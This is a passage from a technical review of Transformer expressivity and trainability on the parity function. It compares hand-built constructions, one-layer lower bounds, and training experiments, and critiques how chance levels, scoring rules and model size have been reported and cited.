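The score shrinks as 1/n², faster than Hahn's lemma requires, because the marker is only 1/n in size and the attention weight that picks it up is also of order 1/n. A larger c barely helps, since tanh(c) never exceeds 1, which limits the score to 2/n² in size. Multiplying the score by a large number in the output layer would give a confident answer at any one length, but the score would still shrink on longer strings.

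The construction is also fragile. One weight, whose correct value is 1, produces k/n. If it were 1.02, a string with fifty 1s would put the marker at position 51, and the network would answer "odd". Chiang and Cholak found that accuracy rises and falls as this weight moves away from 1, which may help explain why none of their training runs reached a solution.

### What layer normalization changes

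Layer normalization can restore the lost confidence, but only in an idealized form. Chiang and Cholak first adapt their network so that normalization doesn't change its answers. They store every number x together with −x, so the mean is zero and subtracting it has no effect. Dividing by √(variance + ε) scales the whole vector by a positive factor, which changes the size of the final score but not its sign.

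They then add a layer that clears everything except the final score s and its negative, leaving the vector (s, −s, 0, …, 0). With d entries, its variance is 2s²/d. If ε is zero, normalization divides s by √(2s²/d), so the size of s cancels and the result is √(d/2) or −√(d/2), depending on the sign of s. After the doubling, the parity network has 18 entries, so the result is 3 or −3 whether the size of s was 0.095 or 0.0000015. A score of 3 corresponds to a probability of about 0.95, and a larger weight in the output layer brings it arbitrarily close to 1 at every length.

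Hahn's lemma doesn't apply here because normalization with ε = 0 is not Lipschitz-continuous. The output jumps from −3 to 3 as s passes through zero, however small the change in s.

Every standard implementation sets ε above zero, so the lemma applies again. With ε = 0.00001, this last normalization can enlarge s by a factor of at most about 316. At a thousand positions, a score of 0.0000015 becomes about 0.0005 instead of 3. Chiang and Cholak ran their network on random strings of increasing length. With ε above zero, the cross-entropy was lower than without normalization but still climbed toward 1 bit. With ε = 0, it did not depend on the length. They conclude that cross-entropy is probably not a useful measure of what an architecture can compute, since it can depend on such a small detail.

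### Constructions that do not need the length in advance

Another idealization is the positional number i/n, which depends on the string's length. For position 5, it is 0.5 in a 10-bit string and 0.25 in a 20-bit one. A model that generates text would have to change the encodings of earlier positions each time it added a token.

Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2025), in *A completely uniform transformer for parity*, removed this dependence with a three-layer construction. It uses a method that lets a network compute any function f of the input length n. The encoding of position i includes the number i·f(i) − (i − 1)·f(i − 1). Over positions 1 to n, these numbers sum to n·f(n) because the other terms cancel, so their average is f(n). A layer that attends equally to all positions therefore outputs f(n), although no position's encoding depends on n.

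The first layer uses this to compute ln n. In the second, each 1 gets the weight 1 and each 0 gets the weight α/n, where α is 0.01. The weighted average of the bits is then

γ = 1 / (1 + α/k − α/n).

For 101, n is now 3 because there is no start token, and γ is about 0.99834. Each position i combines γ with its own encoding into a number that is highest when i = k. These numbers are about −0.00489, −0.00003 and −0.00169 at positions 1, 2 and 3, so position 2 has the highest value, by only about 0.00166.

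The third layer multiplies the numbers by a large factor, uses the products as attention scores, and averages (−1)^i. With a factor of 3,000, the average for the string 101 is about 0.99, close to the +1 that stands for "even". Each length n has finitely many strings, so some factor is large enough for all of them. But the proof gives no bound on how fast the factor must grow with n, and even 101 needs a factor in the thousands. The construction handles strings with no 1s separately.

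*The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of recipes for writing algorithms directly into a Transformer's weights, gives a two-layer alternative that works under a causal mask. It has no positional encoding, because the mask and a start token are enough to tell positions apart. The construction uses layer normalization with ε = 0 and hard attention, which must be the averaging kind because of Hahn's theorem. Kozachinskiy and colleagues note that standard gradient methods cannot train a network with these two features.

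Kozachinskiy and colleagues themselves remove all of these requirements at the cost of a fourth layer. Suppose for now that the string contains at least one 1, and that 1s make up no more than some small fixed share of it. Three layers are then enough, and only the last position has to do any work:

1. The first layer computes γ = 10/(1 + ρ), where ρ = α(1/k − 1/n). This is ten times the γ of the three-layer construction and always lies between 5 and 10. The last position's own encoding supplies ln n, so no separate layer is necessary.
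2. The next layer uses γ as an exponent. Position i gets a weight proportional to i^γ, and the layer averages i¹⁰ under these weights. The result is close to n¹⁰·(11 + ρ)/(21 + 11ρ), so a tiny difference in ρ has become a difference in a very large number.
3. The last of the three layers gives each position a score that is highest at i = k and beats every other score by an amount of order n⁶. It then averages (−1)^i, and on long strings the result is within 0.1 of (−1)^k.

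One more layer at the start makes every string fit the assumption. It splits the string into M strings, where M is a fixed even number. Each keeps every M-th bit, with 0s elsewhere and one extra 1, so each has at least one 1 but not too many. The extra 1s don't affect the overall parity because M is even. In the remaining layers, M heads compute the M parities in parallel, and the last feed-forward layer combines them.

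Hahn's O(1/n) bound does not hold for this network, even though it uses ordinary soft attention and no normalization. The bound requires attention scores to stay within a fixed range at every length, and here the gaps between scores grow with n. The network needs very large numbers to do this. Its encodings grow only polynomially, which the paper presents as making the construction practical for realistic lengths. But one of them is i¹⁰, which reaches 10³⁰ at position 1,000. At position 10,000 it is 10⁴⁰, more than a standard 32-bit number can hold.

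| Construction | Layers | Attention | Positional encoding | Causal mask | Layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and Cholak, 2022 | 2 | Soft | Depends on length (i/n) | No | Optional; with ε = 0 it restores confidence |
| Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2025 | 3 | Soft | Same at all lengths; growth without a known bound | No | None |
| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | 2 | Hard | None, only a start token | Yes | Required, with ε = 0 |
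| Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2026 | 4 | Soft | Same at all lengths; polynomial growth | With or without | None |

It is still unclear whether two or three layers would be enough under the conditions in the last row.

### Why one layer is not enough

All of these networks have at least two layers, and until 2026 nobody knew whether one layer was enough. The existing methods for proving limits on single layers didn't work for parity. One method is to split the input between two people and work out how much they must tell each other to find the answer. For parity, one person only has to tell the other whether their part contains an odd number of 1s, which takes a single bit.

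Kozachinskiy and colleagues used average sensitivity instead. They prove that the average sensitivity of any one-layer Transformer grows no faster than √n times a power of log n. Parity's average sensitivity is n, so a one-layer Transformer cannot compute parity on long enough strings.

The proof starts with the last position, because in a one-layer Transformer only the attention there affects the answer. If the last bit is fixed, so is the query, and each earlier position contributes a term to the weighted average that depends only on its own bit x. If that term is a when x is 0 and b when x is 1, it equals a + (b − a)·x, which is linear in x. The sum of weights that attention divides by is linear in the bits for the same reason. The output of every head is therefore one linear function of the bits divided by another.

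The rest of the network has a fixed size. It adds, multiplies by constants, replaces negative numbers with zero and compares the results. Kozachinskiy and colleagues use a theorem of Tarski and Seidenberg to reduce these operations to checking whether certain polynomials in the bits are positive, zero or negative. Neither the number of polynomials nor their degree grows with n. A theorem that Daniel Kane published in 2014 shows that, for a random string, only about √n of the n possible single-bit flips change the sign of such a polynomial on average, up to powers of log n.

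The bound holds with or without a causal mask and for any fixed number of heads, even with unlimited numerical precision and a positional encoding that depends on the length of the string. It is also nearly the best possible, because a single head can compute majority, whose average sensitivity grows like √n.

The argument does not apply to a second layer because that layer's inputs already depend on the whole string. In Chiang and Cholak's network, the marker at position 2 is 0.25 if the string contains exactly two 1s and 0 otherwise, so its value depends on every bit. The terms of the weighted average are therefore no longer linear in the bits.

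The theorem covers a single network that must work at every length. If the network may grow with the length, one attention layer followed by enough threshold tests can compute parity exactly. Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, showed that when the step after attention is a ratio of polynomials, the number of heads times the degree of that ratio must be at least n/4 for n-bit strings.

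*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) shows that when the step after attention is linear, a single layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, even with vectors of unlimited size and unlimited precision. As with the perceptron, the obstacle is polynomial degree, because multiplying out the denominators of k heads leaves a polynomial in the bits of degree at most k, which is too low for the parity of k + 1 bits.

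### One set of weights for every symmetric function

Nothing in Chiang and Cholak's network is specific to parity except cos(iπ). The network finds the position equal to the number of 1s and reads the label there. Dooley, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers*, observe that you can replace these labels with others and leave every weight as it is. To compute another symmetric function, store −1 at position i if the function should return 1 for strings with i ones, and +1 if it should return 0. These are the labels for three functions on three-bit strings, with the result for 101:

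| Function | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Score for 101 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −0.095 | 0 |
| Majority | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +0.095 | 1 |
| Count divisible by 3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −0.095 | 0 |

Switching from parity to majority requires new labels only at positions 1 and 2. In this sense, a single set of weights can compute any symmetric function of bits at any length, and parity is no harder for it than majority.

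This result is weaker than it may seem, because the positional encoding contains the function's complete table of answers. With an uncomputable encoding, the network can even compute functions that no computer program can. To guard against this, Yang and colleagues recommend requiring that the encodings and weights for all lengths up to N be computable in time polynomial in log N. Parity easily meets this requirement because the label at position i depends only on whether i is odd or even, but most symmetric functions have no such simple rule.

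For strings that contain only one kind of symbol, the same idea needs just one layer. The answer depends only on the string's length, so the positional encoding can store the answer for length i at position i, and the model reads the answer at the last position. This covers (aa)*, the strings with an even number of a's.

For strings over six symbols, however, Dooley and colleagues prove that there are symmetric functions that no soft-attention Transformer can compute, even with unlimited precision. Their proof is a counting argument based on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that a network can label in every possible way as its weights vary. For a Transformer of fixed size, this number grows at most like n⁴, where n is the string length. A symmetric function can assign any output to each combination of symbol counts, and over six symbols the number of combinations grows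 like n⁵. Strings of length 10, for example, have 11 possible combinations over two symbols and 3,003 over six. On long enough strings, there are more combinations than the network can label in every possible way, so it cannot compute some symmetric functions. For three, four or five symbols, the number of combinations grows no faster than n⁴, so the argument does not settle those cases.

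## What did the studies that reported zero accuracy measure?

The exact networks have hand-chosen weights, so they can't tell us what training finds. The best-known evidence against trained Transformers is the 0.0% that Bhattamishra and colleagues reported on parity. That score applies only to strings longer than any in training, and the scoring rule is so strict that flipping a coin would also get 0.0%. On strings of the lengths used in training, Transformers in the same study scored 68.7%.

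### The 2020 experiment

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained their models on 10,000 strings of 2 to 50 bits, then tested them on 2,000 strings from the same range of lengths and another 2,000 of 51 to 100 bits. The models received only strings in the language, which this study defines by an even number of 1s, so every training string had an even count.

As with Shuffle-Dyck, the model had to predict the legal next symbols, including a marker for the end of the string. In parity, a 0 or a 1 can always come next, since later bits can still make the count even. The string may end only if the number of 1s so far is even, so the task amounts to giving the running parity at every position. In 1001, for example, the string may end after the fourth bit but not after any of the first three.

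So each string supplies many labels. If the lengths were spread evenly, the average string had 26 bits, and the training set held about 260,000 labeled positions.

The models were very small, with up to four layers, up to four heads and vectors of 2 to 32 numbers. Across all the languages in the study, they had between 117 and 17,888 parameters. Bhattamishra and colleagues kept them small to prevent them from memorizing the training strings and to make them easier to inspect. For each language they tried about 162 combinations of size, learning rate and type of positional information. Training ran for up to 100 passes through the data, or about 31,000 updates on 32 strings each. The reported score is the mean of the five best combinations.

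For comparison, they trained LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), a type of recurrent network, on the same task. These are the scores on parity, in percent:

| Model | 2–50 bits | 51–100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with positional encodings | 68.7 | 0.0 |
| The same without residual connections | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| LSTM | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The LSTM scores show that the 10,000 strings contained enough information to learn a rule that works at twice the training length, so the zeros come from these Transformers or the way they learn.

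The drop from 68.7 to 23.0 in the second row is harder to interpret. Residual connections allow a shortcut on (aa)*, memorizing which positions are even, but that shortcut can't solve parity, so the drop probably has another cause. Without residual connections, the vector at each position after attention is only an average, and the position's own bit no longer reaches the feed-forward layer directly.

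### Why 0.0% is not worse than guessing

Both Transformer scores are every-step accuracy, which counts a string as correct only if the prediction at every position is correct. Guessing by coin flip at each position of a 75-bit string would get the whole string right about once in 38 billion trillion tries. If each string instead had a single yes-or-no label, coin flips would score 50% on average. Bhattamishra and colleagues note this difference and put the chance level of their task close to 0.

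Much better models than a coin also score close to zero. If a model is right at each position with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets a whole string of n bits right with probability pⁿ:

| Accuracy at each position | 25 bits | 50 bits | 75 bits | 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.000003% | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| 90% | 7.2% | 0.5% | 0.04% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 27.7% | 7.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
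| 99% | 77.8% | 60.5% | 47.1% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 97.5% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.5% |

A model that was right at 88% of positions would get every position right in only about 0.02% of strings between 51 and 100 bits long, which rounds to 0.0. A score of 0.0 could therefore come from this model or from one that guesses at random. It rules out a model that has nearly learned the rule, since 99% accuracy at each position would give a score of about 47% on the same lengths.

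Reversing the same calculation makes the result on trained lengths look better. If lengths are evenly spread and errors are independent, a score of 68.7% corresponds to being right at about 98.5% of positions, and 23.0% to about 93%.

But errors need not be independent. A model that was perfect on strings of up to 35 bits and failed on all longer ones would also score about 69%. Errors also spoil fewer strings when they are clustered. A model that is perfect on half of all 75-bit strings and guesses on the other half is right at 75% of positions and scores 50%, whereas the formula would give it less than one chance in a billion of getting a string right. Bhattamishra and colleagues report only whole-string scores for parity, and these are consistent with either independent or clustered errors.

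Because of the causal mask, the model's outputs at the first 50 positions of a 60-bit string are the same as if the string had ended there, so the added difficulty of a longer string comes entirely from position 51 onward. A model that got the first 50 positions right and then guessed would get all of a 60-bit string right once in 1,024 tries, and all of a 75-bit string right once in about 34 million. In both cases it would still be right at more than 80% of the positions.

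Bhattamishra and colleagues use this strict rule because, they argue, a yes-or-no label lets a model succeed through statistical regularities in the examples. They cite earlier work on balanced brackets, in which LSTMs trained on yes-or-no labels for random strings failed on strings chosen to be hard for them, while LSTMs trained to predict legal symbols learned the correct mechanism. A yes-or-no test also needs strings with both labels. If every string had an even number of 1s, a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%.

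Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) make the opposite case in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*. They argue that because the theorems about what Transformers can compute concern machines that accept or reject whole strings, experiments should train networks to do the same. Tasks such as predicting the next symbol correspond to the theory only informally. Their own data sets have equal numbers of strings inside and outside the language, so chance accuracy is near 50%.

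Under a causal mask, classifying the parity of a whole string and classifying the parity of each of its prefixes require the same computation, provided that the positional encodings do not depend on the total length. The choice of task still changes how much the model learns from each string and how much one mistake lowers the score. A model with 95% accuracy on single 75-bit strings would look accurate if scored only on the last position, but very poor if one wrong prefix made the whole string count as wrong.

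### Failure with the right positional encodings

Chiang and Cholak gave their Transformers one advantage by using the same positional encodings, two layers and two heads as their hand-built solution. Each vector had 16 numbers, and the feed-forward layers had 64 hidden units.

Chiang and Cholak used a standard training recipe, with the PyTorch library's default starting weights and the Adam optimizer at a learning rate of 0.0003. They placed layer normalization after each residual connection. They left out dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, because it did not seem to help. The model did not learn parity with these settings or with many others that they tried but do not list.

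They don't report the scores for these runs or the lengths of the strings. Their models gave one yes-or-no answer per string, so a complete failure would give an accuracy of about 50%, not zero. The same recipe succeeded on "the first bit is 1", so it was not broken in general.

To explain why training misses their solution, they started from the exact weights, with layer normalization and ε = 0, and varied only the fragile weight that produces k/n, where k is the number of 1s. The loss, which is the error that training reduces, is zero when this weight has its correct value of 1. Near that value, the loss rises and falls so rapidly that a small change in the weight would make the solution hard to recover.

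The arithmetic of the construction accounts for these swings. A weight of w moves the marker from position k to about w·k, so the answer is wrong while w·k is closest to k + 1 and right again once it is closest to k + 2. These are the approximate ranges of w just above 1 in which the answer is wrong:

| Number of 1s in the string | Wrong answer for w between |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 and 1.15 |
| 50 | 1.01 and 1.03 |
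| 500 | 1.001 and 1.003 |

The ranges differ for each count, so the loss averaged over many strings has many small dips. At w = 1.04, a string with fifty 1s has its marker at position 52 and gets the right answer, but a string with twenty-five 1s has its marker at position 26 and gets the wrong one. Gradient descent methods such as Adam adjust each weight according to the slope of the loss nearby, and at 1.04 that slope does not reliably indicate that the best value is 1.

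This experiment concerns one weight of one solution, with every other weight already correct. Chiang and Cholak offer it as a reason their own construction is hard to find, and it can't rule out other solutions that training might reach more easily. The failed training runs are broader evidence, but only about models of roughly this size, trained in roughly this way.

### One label per string or one per position

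Bhattamishra and colleagues' 2020 models learned a good deal about parity at the trained lengths, while Chiang and Cholak's apparently learned nothing useful. One possible reason is that the 2020 models received a label at every position, including after the first and second bits, where the problem is trivial, whereas Chiang and Cholak's received only one label for the whole string.

A later experiment supports this explanation. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) trained Transformers with two layers and four heads on strings of 20 to 300 bits. No model trained only on the final answer beat the 50% chance level at any length, with or without a causal mask, or with blank tokens added after the string to give the model more room to compute.

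They then gave the masked model the running parity as a label at every position, much like the labels in the 2020 study. It did better on short strings, but its accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. For the other versions, the extra labels showed whether the string had at least j ones, for each j from 1 to n, which is what the hidden units of the 1986 parity network compute. With these labels, the model without a mask was nearly perfect on strings of up to about 200 bits.

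Small Transformers also fail under a yes-or-no score, so the strict scoring rule did not create the difficulty. But the result depends heavily on the labels as well as the architecture. The comparison with Chiang and Cholak is only suggestive, since the two studies differ in positional encodings and in the length and number of their training strings.

### How later papers cite these results

In their introduction, Chiang and Cholak say that Transformers cannot learn parity and present their result as agreeing with the 2020 study. This wording leaves out the 68.7% accuracy on trained lengths and the size of the models in both studies. Later in the paper, they write more carefully that the 2020 experiments suggest that Transformers "have difficulty learning some regular languages".

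Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) write in their survey of the theory, *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, that Transformers fail in practice to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits. The 2020 models scored 68.7% in that range and zero on strings of 51 to 100 bits. The survey's claim is defensible if "learn" means getting every string right, but it leaves out that a string counted as correct only if the model was right at every position. Under that rule, a model could miss almost a third of the strings while being right at about 98.5% of positions.

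The omission matters because Strobl and colleagues use the result to argue that limits proved for strings of unbounded length can have consequences at modest lengths. The experiment is weak evidence for that, since models with fewer than 18,000 parameters could have fallen short at 50 bits because they were too small. Bhattamishra and colleagues themselves noted that Hahn's theorem applies only to very long strings and concerns what Transformers can compute, not what they learn.

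Similarly, *A Transformer with Stack Attention* (2024) says the 2020 study found that Transformers fail to recognize (aa)*. This is correct in the formal sense, where recognizing a language means being right at every length, but it leaves out the perfect scores at trained lengths and, with the encoding cos(nπ), on longer strings too.

Other papers describe the parity result more accurately, such as *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods that reports it as a failure to generalize to longer sequences. But the survey attributes the failure to soft attention, which it describes as mixing position information with content information. The 2020 experiment did not test that explanation. Soft attention also can't be the whole reason, since the two-layer network that Chiang and Cholak built by hand uses it and makes no errors.

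Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, distinguish the difficulty of training from the failure of solutions for short strings on longer ones. They also write that Chiang and Cholak confirmed that gradient training could not in practice find a solution like their own. This describes the outcome fairly but omits that the models had only two layers and vectors of 16 numbers, so a reader could easily take it as a result about Transformers of any size.

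*Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* (2024) recommends separating fitting from length generalization when reading this literature. The models in the 2020 study that scored zero failed at length generalization, whereas Chiang and Cholak's models, and the 2025 models trained on final answers alone, failed earlier, at fitting. If a larger Transformer succeeded on 40-bit strings, that would therefore contradict a general claim that Transformers cannot learn parity, but not the 0.0% reported in 2020.

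## Which trained Transformers do learn parity, and does model size explain it?

Two-layer Transformers with 128-dimensional vectors learn parity on strings of up to about 30 bits when every string has the same length. Narrower ones mostly learn it on mixed lengths of up to 40 bits if the training labels include the running parity. The wider models were much larger than those Chiang and Cholak trained without success, but they also trained on a very large number of strings, all of one length. No study discussed here varies only model size and tests at the training lengths, so the evidence that size explains the difference is circumstantial.

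### Training on one length at a time

Hahn and Rofin trained ten models for each string length from 4 to 30 bits, each starting from different random weights. The models were encoders, which have no causal mask, with two layers, two attention heads and learned positional encodings. Each model's attention matrices alone hold about 131,000 weights, more than seven times the total in the largest model from the 2020 study by Bhattamishra and colleagues. Training lasted 10,000 steps, each using 1,024 new random strings. The model output one number per string, at the last position, and the target was 0 or 1.

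Hahn and Rofin wanted to study models that really compute parity, so they discarded every run whose mean squared error on the evaluation strings stayed above 0.001. An output on the wrong side of 0.5 has a squared error of at least 0.25, so the models they kept got at most four strings in 1,000 wrong, whereas guessing would get about half wrong.

Hahn and Rofin don't say how many parity runs met this standard, but you can estimate the number from the correlation they report between string length and sharpness, which measures how much a fitted model's output changes when its weights are nudged at random. For parity the correlation is 0.88, with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻⁷², which implies about 220 data points. All 270 runs (27 lengths with ten runs each) would have given a p-value of about 10⁻⁸⁸. If each data point is one run, roughly four in five parity runs converged. The same calculation for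 majority gives about 270 points, so nearly every majority run converged. The estimate doesn't show at which lengths the parity runs failed. In a separate experiment on 25-bit strings, Hahn and Rofin average the results of 39 converged runs, again without saying how many they started.

At short lengths, these models could simply have memorized the answers. Over 10,000 steps a model sees 10.24 million strings, which is enough to cover every string of 10 bits thousands of times but only a small part of the strings of 30 bits:

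| String length | Possible strings | Share seen by the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% |
| 20 | about 1 million | over 99.9% |
| 23 | about 8.4 million | 70% |
| 25 | about 33.5 million | 26% |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | 1% |

At 25 bits, a model that had memorized every training string and guessed on the rest would score about 63% on random strings. The converged runs scored at least 99.6%, so they must have learned a rule that works on unseen strings. The 39 runs at length 25 are therefore much stronger evidence than success at 10 or 15 bits.

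The task is also easier when all inputs have the same length, because the share of 1s then determines their number. When lengths vary, the model has to combine the share with the length to get that number.

In experiments on much longer strings, Hahn and Rofin shrank the vectors to four numbers to save computation, and they report that training on parity was not feasible in that setting. Because those runs changed both the length and the width, they don't show whether a model with 128 numbers per vector could learn parity on 50-bit or 100-bit strings.

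Sälzer and colleagues cite this paper as one of eight that together show that Transformers train efficiently on majority but not on parity. This fairly describes how easily the two functions train, but readers could easily take it to mean that the parity runs failed, when most of them probably succeeded.

Chiang and Cholak, whose models did not learn parity, used the same number of layers and heads and the same learning rate. The most visible difference is the width, 16 numbers per vector against 128. These two studies come closer than any others in the literature to showing that size decides the outcome. But they also differ in positional encoding and loss function, and Chiang and Cholak do not report how many strings they used or how long the strings were.

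### Mixed lengths and extra labels

Butoi and colleagues trained Transformers on a fixed set of 10,000 strings of 0 to 40 bits, half of them with an odd number of 1s. The models had a causal mask, a start token, sine and cosine positional encodings, five layers and eight heads. They had about 64,000 parameters, which implies a width of 32.

The main task was to say whether the whole string had an odd number of 1s. Some models also received extra training signals, but only on the odd strings. One signal was next-symbol prediction, the task from the 2020 study. It reveals the running parity because a string may end only where the number of 1s so far is odd. The other was ordinary language modeling, in which the model predicts the symbol that actually comes next.

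For each combination, Butoi and colleagues trained ten models with randomly chosen learning rates and batch sizes. They then picked the model with the lowest error on a separate set of strings of up to 40 bits. These are the scores of the models they picked, in percent:

| Training signal | Training strings | New strings of up to 40 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-string answer only | 71.3 | 60.1 |
| With language modeling | 76.4 | 68.0 |
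| With next-symbol prediction | 96.9 | 95.3 |
| With both | 90.9 | 87.4 |

Next-symbol prediction raised the score from 60.1% to 95.3% with the same architecture, size and training strings. This is the clearest controlled result on what makes parity learnable for a Transformer. Language modeling helped much less, probably because it reveals the parity only once per string, where the string ends, while next-symbol prediction reveals it at every position, about 100,000 times over the training set.

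When trained with only the whole-string answer, the model did not even fit its training strings, so it wasn't memorizing them. Its 60.1% test accuracy could reflect very little learning, since a model that solved the shortest fifth of the test strings and guessed on the others would score 60%.

The 95.3% is more consistent with the 2020 study than it seems, because the two studies score differently. Butoi and colleagues score only the answer for the whole string. The 68.7% that Bhattamishra and colleagues reported counts a string as correct only if the model is right at every step, so their models' accuracy at the last position must have been at least that high and was probably well above it. Both results are what you would expect from small models that have learned most of the running parity up to 40 or 50 bits.

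### The number of strings

Butoi and colleagues trained their models on about a thousandth as many different strings as Hahn and Rofin did. Training could make up to 1,000 passes over the 10,000 strings, but it stopped if ten passes brought no improvement on the validation strings. This rule may have hurt the Transformers' results, because Hahn and Rofin found that the loss on parity drops suddenly during training. A run that had not yet reached that drop would stop after about 100,000 string presentations, while Hahn and Rofin's runs always continued to 10.24 million.

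More strings do not simply make the task easier, however. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) reports experiments with a GPT-style Transformer on noisy sparse parity. The difficulty of the task grows with a size parameter d, and at d = 18 the model failed in two different ways:

- With 2,400 training examples, it reached 99.3% on the training set and 53.7% on the test set. It had memorized the examples.
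- With 80,000 examples, it reached only 50.6% on the training set. It had too many examples to memorize and had not found the rule within its training time.

More varied data made training much slower. If a study uses more strings without training for longer, a model that would have memorized a smaller set may appear to learn nothing. When the training examples came directly from the random process that defines the task, the GPT-style model failed for every d above 10. Hahn and Rofin's models succeeded at larger sizes, but they trained on strings without noise and saw a new batch at every step.

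### The one controlled test of size

Butoi and colleagues also tested whether their models were just too small by training Transformers with about 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 parameters, keeping the data and the number of layers the same. With five layers, these sizes correspond to widths of about 24, 32 and 48. On parity, the best of ten runs scored 54% at every size. From this and their other tasks, they conclude that the limits come from the architecture, not the size of the models.

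This experiment supports a narrower conclusion about parity. The test strings had 0 to 500 bits, spread evenly across lengths, and only about 8% of them had lengths seen in training. A model that was perfect up to 40 bits and guessed on everything longer would score 54%. A model that had learned almost nothing could get the same score if the way the strings were generated made the answers slightly easier to guess.

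That help comes from a slight imbalance in the data. To produce an odd string, Butoi and colleagues take a random walk on the two-state machine, choosing each available option with equal probability. In the "even" state the options are a 0 or a 1. In the "odd" state the string may also end, so each symbol has a probability of one third instead of one half. For a fixed string length, the machine spends 60% of its time in "even" and 40% in "odd", and it changes state, writing a 1, 48% of the time.

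Roughly half of the even strings are random bits, of which 50% are 1s, and the rest were made from odd strings by a few random edits. A model using only the share of 1s could exploit this difference to score about 52% on strings of up to 40 bits and about 56% on strings of up to 500. Chance level on the long test is therefore slightly above 50%, and the 54% in the size experiment is no better than this shortcut would give.

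The sweep shows that making the model four times larger does not help with much longer strings. It can't show whether larger models fit parity better at the trained lengths, which is what the studies disagree about. Its models were trained only on the whole-string answer, and the largest was still much narrower than Hahn and Rofin's.

The small models do not obviously lack capacity. The 1986 scheme would need 40 hidden units for 40-bit strings, while Chiang and Cholak's models had 64 in each feed-forward layer and those of Butoi and colleagues had about 128. So if size matters at these lengths, it is more likely to make a solution easier to find than to make one possible.

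### Layers are a different kind of size

The number of layers could matter separately from the number of parameters. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a programming language with a compiler that turns programs into Transformer weights. Its parity program runs the two-state machine across the layers. Every position starts with its own bit, and only the first position counts as finished. In each layer, an unfinished position whose left neighbor is finished combines the neighbor's parity with its own bit and becomes finished too.

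On the input 101, the first layer changes the second position to 1, because 1 ⊕ 0 = 1. The second layer changes the third position to 0, because 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The positions then hold the running parity, 1, 1, 0. A string of N bits takes N − 1 layers, but all the layers share the same weights, so extra depth adds no parameters.

A scheme that merges blocks needs fewer layers. After one layer, each position can hold the parity of the last two bits, and each further layer can double that span, reaching 32 bits after five layers. Depth therefore has an advantage, and five layers would be enough for most of the strings in the experiments of Butoi and colleagues.

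Hahn and Rofin's models cannot have worked in either way at 25 bits, because with two heads that each copy from one position, a position can combine at most three blocks per layer, or nine bits after two layers. These models must have drawn on many positions at once, as a network that counts does. Even so, the shallow, wide models did better than the deep, narrow ones when the whole-string answer was the only training signal. The two studies also differ in data and string lengths, so this doesn't show that depth is useless.

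### Best run or average run

Training on parity often either works or fails completely, so a study's conclusion can depend on how it summarizes its runs. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) provides the clearest evidence, with 300 runs for each setting on sparse parity, where the answer depends on 4 of 20 bits. The experiments vary the noise level, which is the share of input bits that are flipped. The Transformers' final accuracies clustered near the best possible value on sparse majority functions but split into two separate groups on sparse parity, so an average over all the parity runs would describe neither group.

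Studies summarize their training runs in different ways, so their scores are not directly comparable. Butoi and colleagues report the run that did best on the validation strings, Hahn and Rofin report only the runs that succeeded, and Bhattamishra and colleagues average the five best combinations of settings. If one run in five learns the rule perfectly and the others stay at 50%, the average score is 60%, but the best of ten runs will score 100% about nine times out of ten.

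*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) contains a less obvious example, in which small Transformers had to multiply a sequence of permutations of five objects without writing out intermediate steps. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of swaps, and even otherwise. The product is odd exactly when the sequence contains an odd number of odd permutations, so a model that works out whether the product is odd has solved parity.

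There are 120 permutations of five objects, so guessing is right 0.83% of the time. Guessing only among the 60 permutations with the correct parity is right 1.67% of the time. Some runs scored between 1.46% and 2.00%, and these classified products as odd or even with at least 95% accuracy. The others scored between 0.68% and 0.96%, and their accuracy on parity was at most about 55%. Different random seeds were enough to make some runs learn parity and others fail.

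Another experiment in *Ceiling of a Task* trained Transformers to multiply elements of a group with 60 members. Part of the answer is a quantity with 15 possible values that depends only on how many of each element the sequence contains, as parity depends only on the number of 1s. In six runs on sequences of 64 and 128 elements, the models got this quantity right at least 99.9% of the time, measured at every position from the 16th on. They got the full product right only a quarter of the time, the rate expected from knowing this quantity and guessing the rest. Because these sequences are longer than 30 elements and parity has only two possible values, 30 bits is unlikely to be a general limit for Transformers.

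### The studies side by side

The scores below are percentages. "Final" means the model was trained on one answer for the whole string, and "running" means it was trained on an answer at each position, with or without the final answer.

| Study | Layers and width | Training strings | Signal | Chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2020 | Up to 4 layers, width up to 32 | 10,000, of 2–50 bits | Running | About 0, since every position must be right | 68.7 at trained lengths, 0.0 on 51–100 bits |
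| Chiang and Cholak, 2022 | 2 layers, width 16 | Not reported | Final | 50 | Did not learn |
| Hahn and Rofin, 2024 | 2 layers, width 128 | Up to 10.24 million, one length from 4 to 30 bits | Final | 50 | At least 99.6 in the runs they kept, probably four in five |
| Butoi and colleagues, 2024 | 5 layers, width about 32 | 10,000, of 0–40 bits | Final | About 52 | 60.1 |
| Butoi and colleagues, 2024 | 5 layers, width about 32 | The same | Running | About 52 | 95.3 |
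| Butoi and colleagues, 2024, size sweep | 5 layers, width about 24 to 48 | The same | Final | About 56 | 54 at every size, on 0–500 bits |
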